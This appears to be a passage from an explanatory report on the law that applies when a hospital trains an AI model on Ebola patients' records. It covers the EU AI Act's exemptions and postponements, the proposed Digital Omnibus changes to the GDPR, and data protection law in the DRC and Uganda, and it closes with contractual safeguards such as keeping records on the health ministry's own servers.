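The AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and development before a system goes into use. The hospital can therefore train its model without complying with the Act, but it must still comply with the GDPR. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Once doctors use the model on patients, it will probably count as high-risk, as emergency triage systems do, and the hospital and the developer will have duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

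Developers of high-risk systems normally have to complete a conformity assessment before the systems can be used. Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets an authority temporarily allow a system into use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. Postponing the assessment but keeping the requirements seems right after the experience of 2020. Software that counts as a medical device follows the emergency exceptions in medical device law instead.

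Hospitals will have longer to prepare for these duties. In June, the European Parliament gave final approval, by 423 votes to 57, to amendments that postpone parts of the AI Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Member states had entered the negotiations asking to delay the rules until December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*.

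### The Digital Omnibus

Another proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR itself. The European Commission published it in November 2025, and it is not yet law. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree on its position in February, and the two sides cannot negotiate until it does.

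The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that coded data would more often fall outside the GDPR. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states kept the existing definition but added standards for coding data. The EDPB, which feared the effect of a narrower definition on coded data, supported them.

The main dispute is about AI. The member states want to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. noyb, an Austrian campaign group, argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make nearly any use of data "in the context of AI" lawful and that the supposed safeguards add nothing to existing law. That may be an overstatement, since Rudl reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, with a right to object, and the Council of the EU's June draft kept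 the exception for cases where people's interests outweigh the company's. Rudl still calls the legal basis shaky. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' overall position.

The hospital would gain little from this part of the reform. A public hospital would still rely on its public task as its legal basis. The June draft allows AI developers to keep sensitive information that gets into a training set by accident and that they cannot reasonably remove. It expressly excludes projects that need such information, such as a model built from patient records, so the hospital would still have to find a ground under Article 9 for using health data.

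### Where the GDPR stops

None of this law governs how a Congolese hospital uses the data of a patient in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever the patients live, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Belgian university that trained a model on Ebola patients' records from Ituri would have to comply with the GDPR, but an American university doing the same work normally would not. WHO has its own data protection rules, but as a UN agency it is immune from national courts.

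The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has had general data protection rules since March 2023, when it adopted its Digital Code. Much of the code resembles the GDPR. It treats consent as the normal basis for using personal data but allows others, gives health data extra protection and restricts transfers to countries without adequate safeguards. It would cover the lists of contacts whom health workers check for 21 days. But the code relied on a supervisory authority that did not exist when it took effect, so people had no office to receive their complaints. In an area with armed conflict and poor phone coverage, most patients will never learn that a researcher has used their records.

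Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 also requires consent, with exceptions for public duties and medical purposes. Organisations may reuse data to reduce a serious and imminent threat to public health, or for research if they don't publish the data in a form that identifies anyone. Data may leave Uganda only if the other country protects them equally well or the person concerned agrees. The Act is also written to cover organisations abroad that handle Ugandans' data, and the regulator has begun to enforce it. In July 2025 the regulator found that Google had broken the law by failing to register and by sending data abroad without showing that they would be protected.

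So a model trained on patients from both sides of the border would be subject to at least two African laws, and to the GDPR as well if a European partner took part. Both countries have reasons to care about the export of samples and data. During the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, foreign laboratories took home thousands of blood samples from Ebola patients, many of whom did not know. Humanitarian groups also pressed for access to phone records. The lawyer Sean McDonald argued in *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016) that using Liberians' records without consent could be illegal and that nobody had shown it would help.

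Research on the present outbreak has sometimes needed less personal data. The DRC-led study of population movement used anonymised phone data, which need not expose anyone if the groups are large enough. A model that predicts which patients will die needs individual records, but a health ministry in a country with a weak regulator can still protect people through its contracts. It can keep the records on its own servers, require foreign researchers to send their programs in, as OpenSAFELY does, and grant access only in return for a share in any treatment that results. A European or American university that signed such a contract would have to honour it, whatever data protection law applied at home.
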